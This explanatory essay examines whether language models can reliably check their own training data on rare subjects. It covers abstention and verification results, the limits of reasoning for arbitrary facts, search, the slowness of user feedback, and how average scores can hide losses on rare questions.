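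GPT-5.4 Nano, a small model, refused to answer most of Davidson and colleagues' questions on poorly covered subjects, where its accuracy was close to zero. When the researchers gave it an answer and asked whether it was correct, it no longer abstained. The model had apparently learned to avoid a kind of question, or at least did not apply the same caution when judging answers. This is a serious weakness if developers use the model to approve its own training data.

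### Can better reasoning make up for missing examples?

A model that reasons well can handle a rare case in ways that don't depend on how often it has seen similar ones. It can apply a general principle, as the largest models did when they checked sudoku puzzles. A doctor who has never seen a particular disease can still rule out a proposed cause that would not produce the patient's symptoms, and a model might do the same. Reasoning is most promising for rare combinations of familiar parts, because the model may have learned each part from common examples.

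Reasoning is much less useful for an arbitrary fact. No principle gives an obscure person's birthday, and thinking for longer can only bring up what the model has stored. Davidson and colleagues found that more reasoning effort made no meaningful difference to how accurately the newest models produced facts or, overall, to how well they verified them. It made the OpenAI models more likely to accept both true and false statements. (Calderon and colleagues did find that thinking improved recall, but they compared thinking with no thinking, on facts from Wikipedia.)

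A good reasoner can also look for evidence it lacks, by searching for a document, running a program or asking a person. This answers the objection that a judge shares the gaps of the model it judges, because the missing information comes from elsewhere. But it works only if the model detects that it needs to look. A model that is confident in a common but wrong answer may not search, just as the Waymo cars drove past school buses without requesting help. Developers can reduce this risk by requiring a search for certain kinds of question, however confident the model is.

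A model could even write questions that it expects to get wrong. Experts could then spend their time on the questions where the model's votes are split, or keep changing during training, instead of on a random sample. This would find weaknesses much faster than waiting for users to complain. It would still miss the questions on which the model is consistently wrong, and the model can't mark its own answers to the rest.

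Feedback from users is especially slow for rare cases. If users ask about a subject 50 times a year and report a mistake 1% of the time, the developers can expect one report every two years, and they may not be able to tell whether it is right.

Developers also tend to choose between versions of a model by average score. Suppose a round of self-training raises accuracy by 0.5 points on common questions, which make up 99% of a test, and lowers it by 20 points on the rare questions that make up the other 1%. The average rises by about 0.3 points, so the new version looks better. Scoring the rare questions separately would reveal the loss, but the right answers have to come from outside the model.
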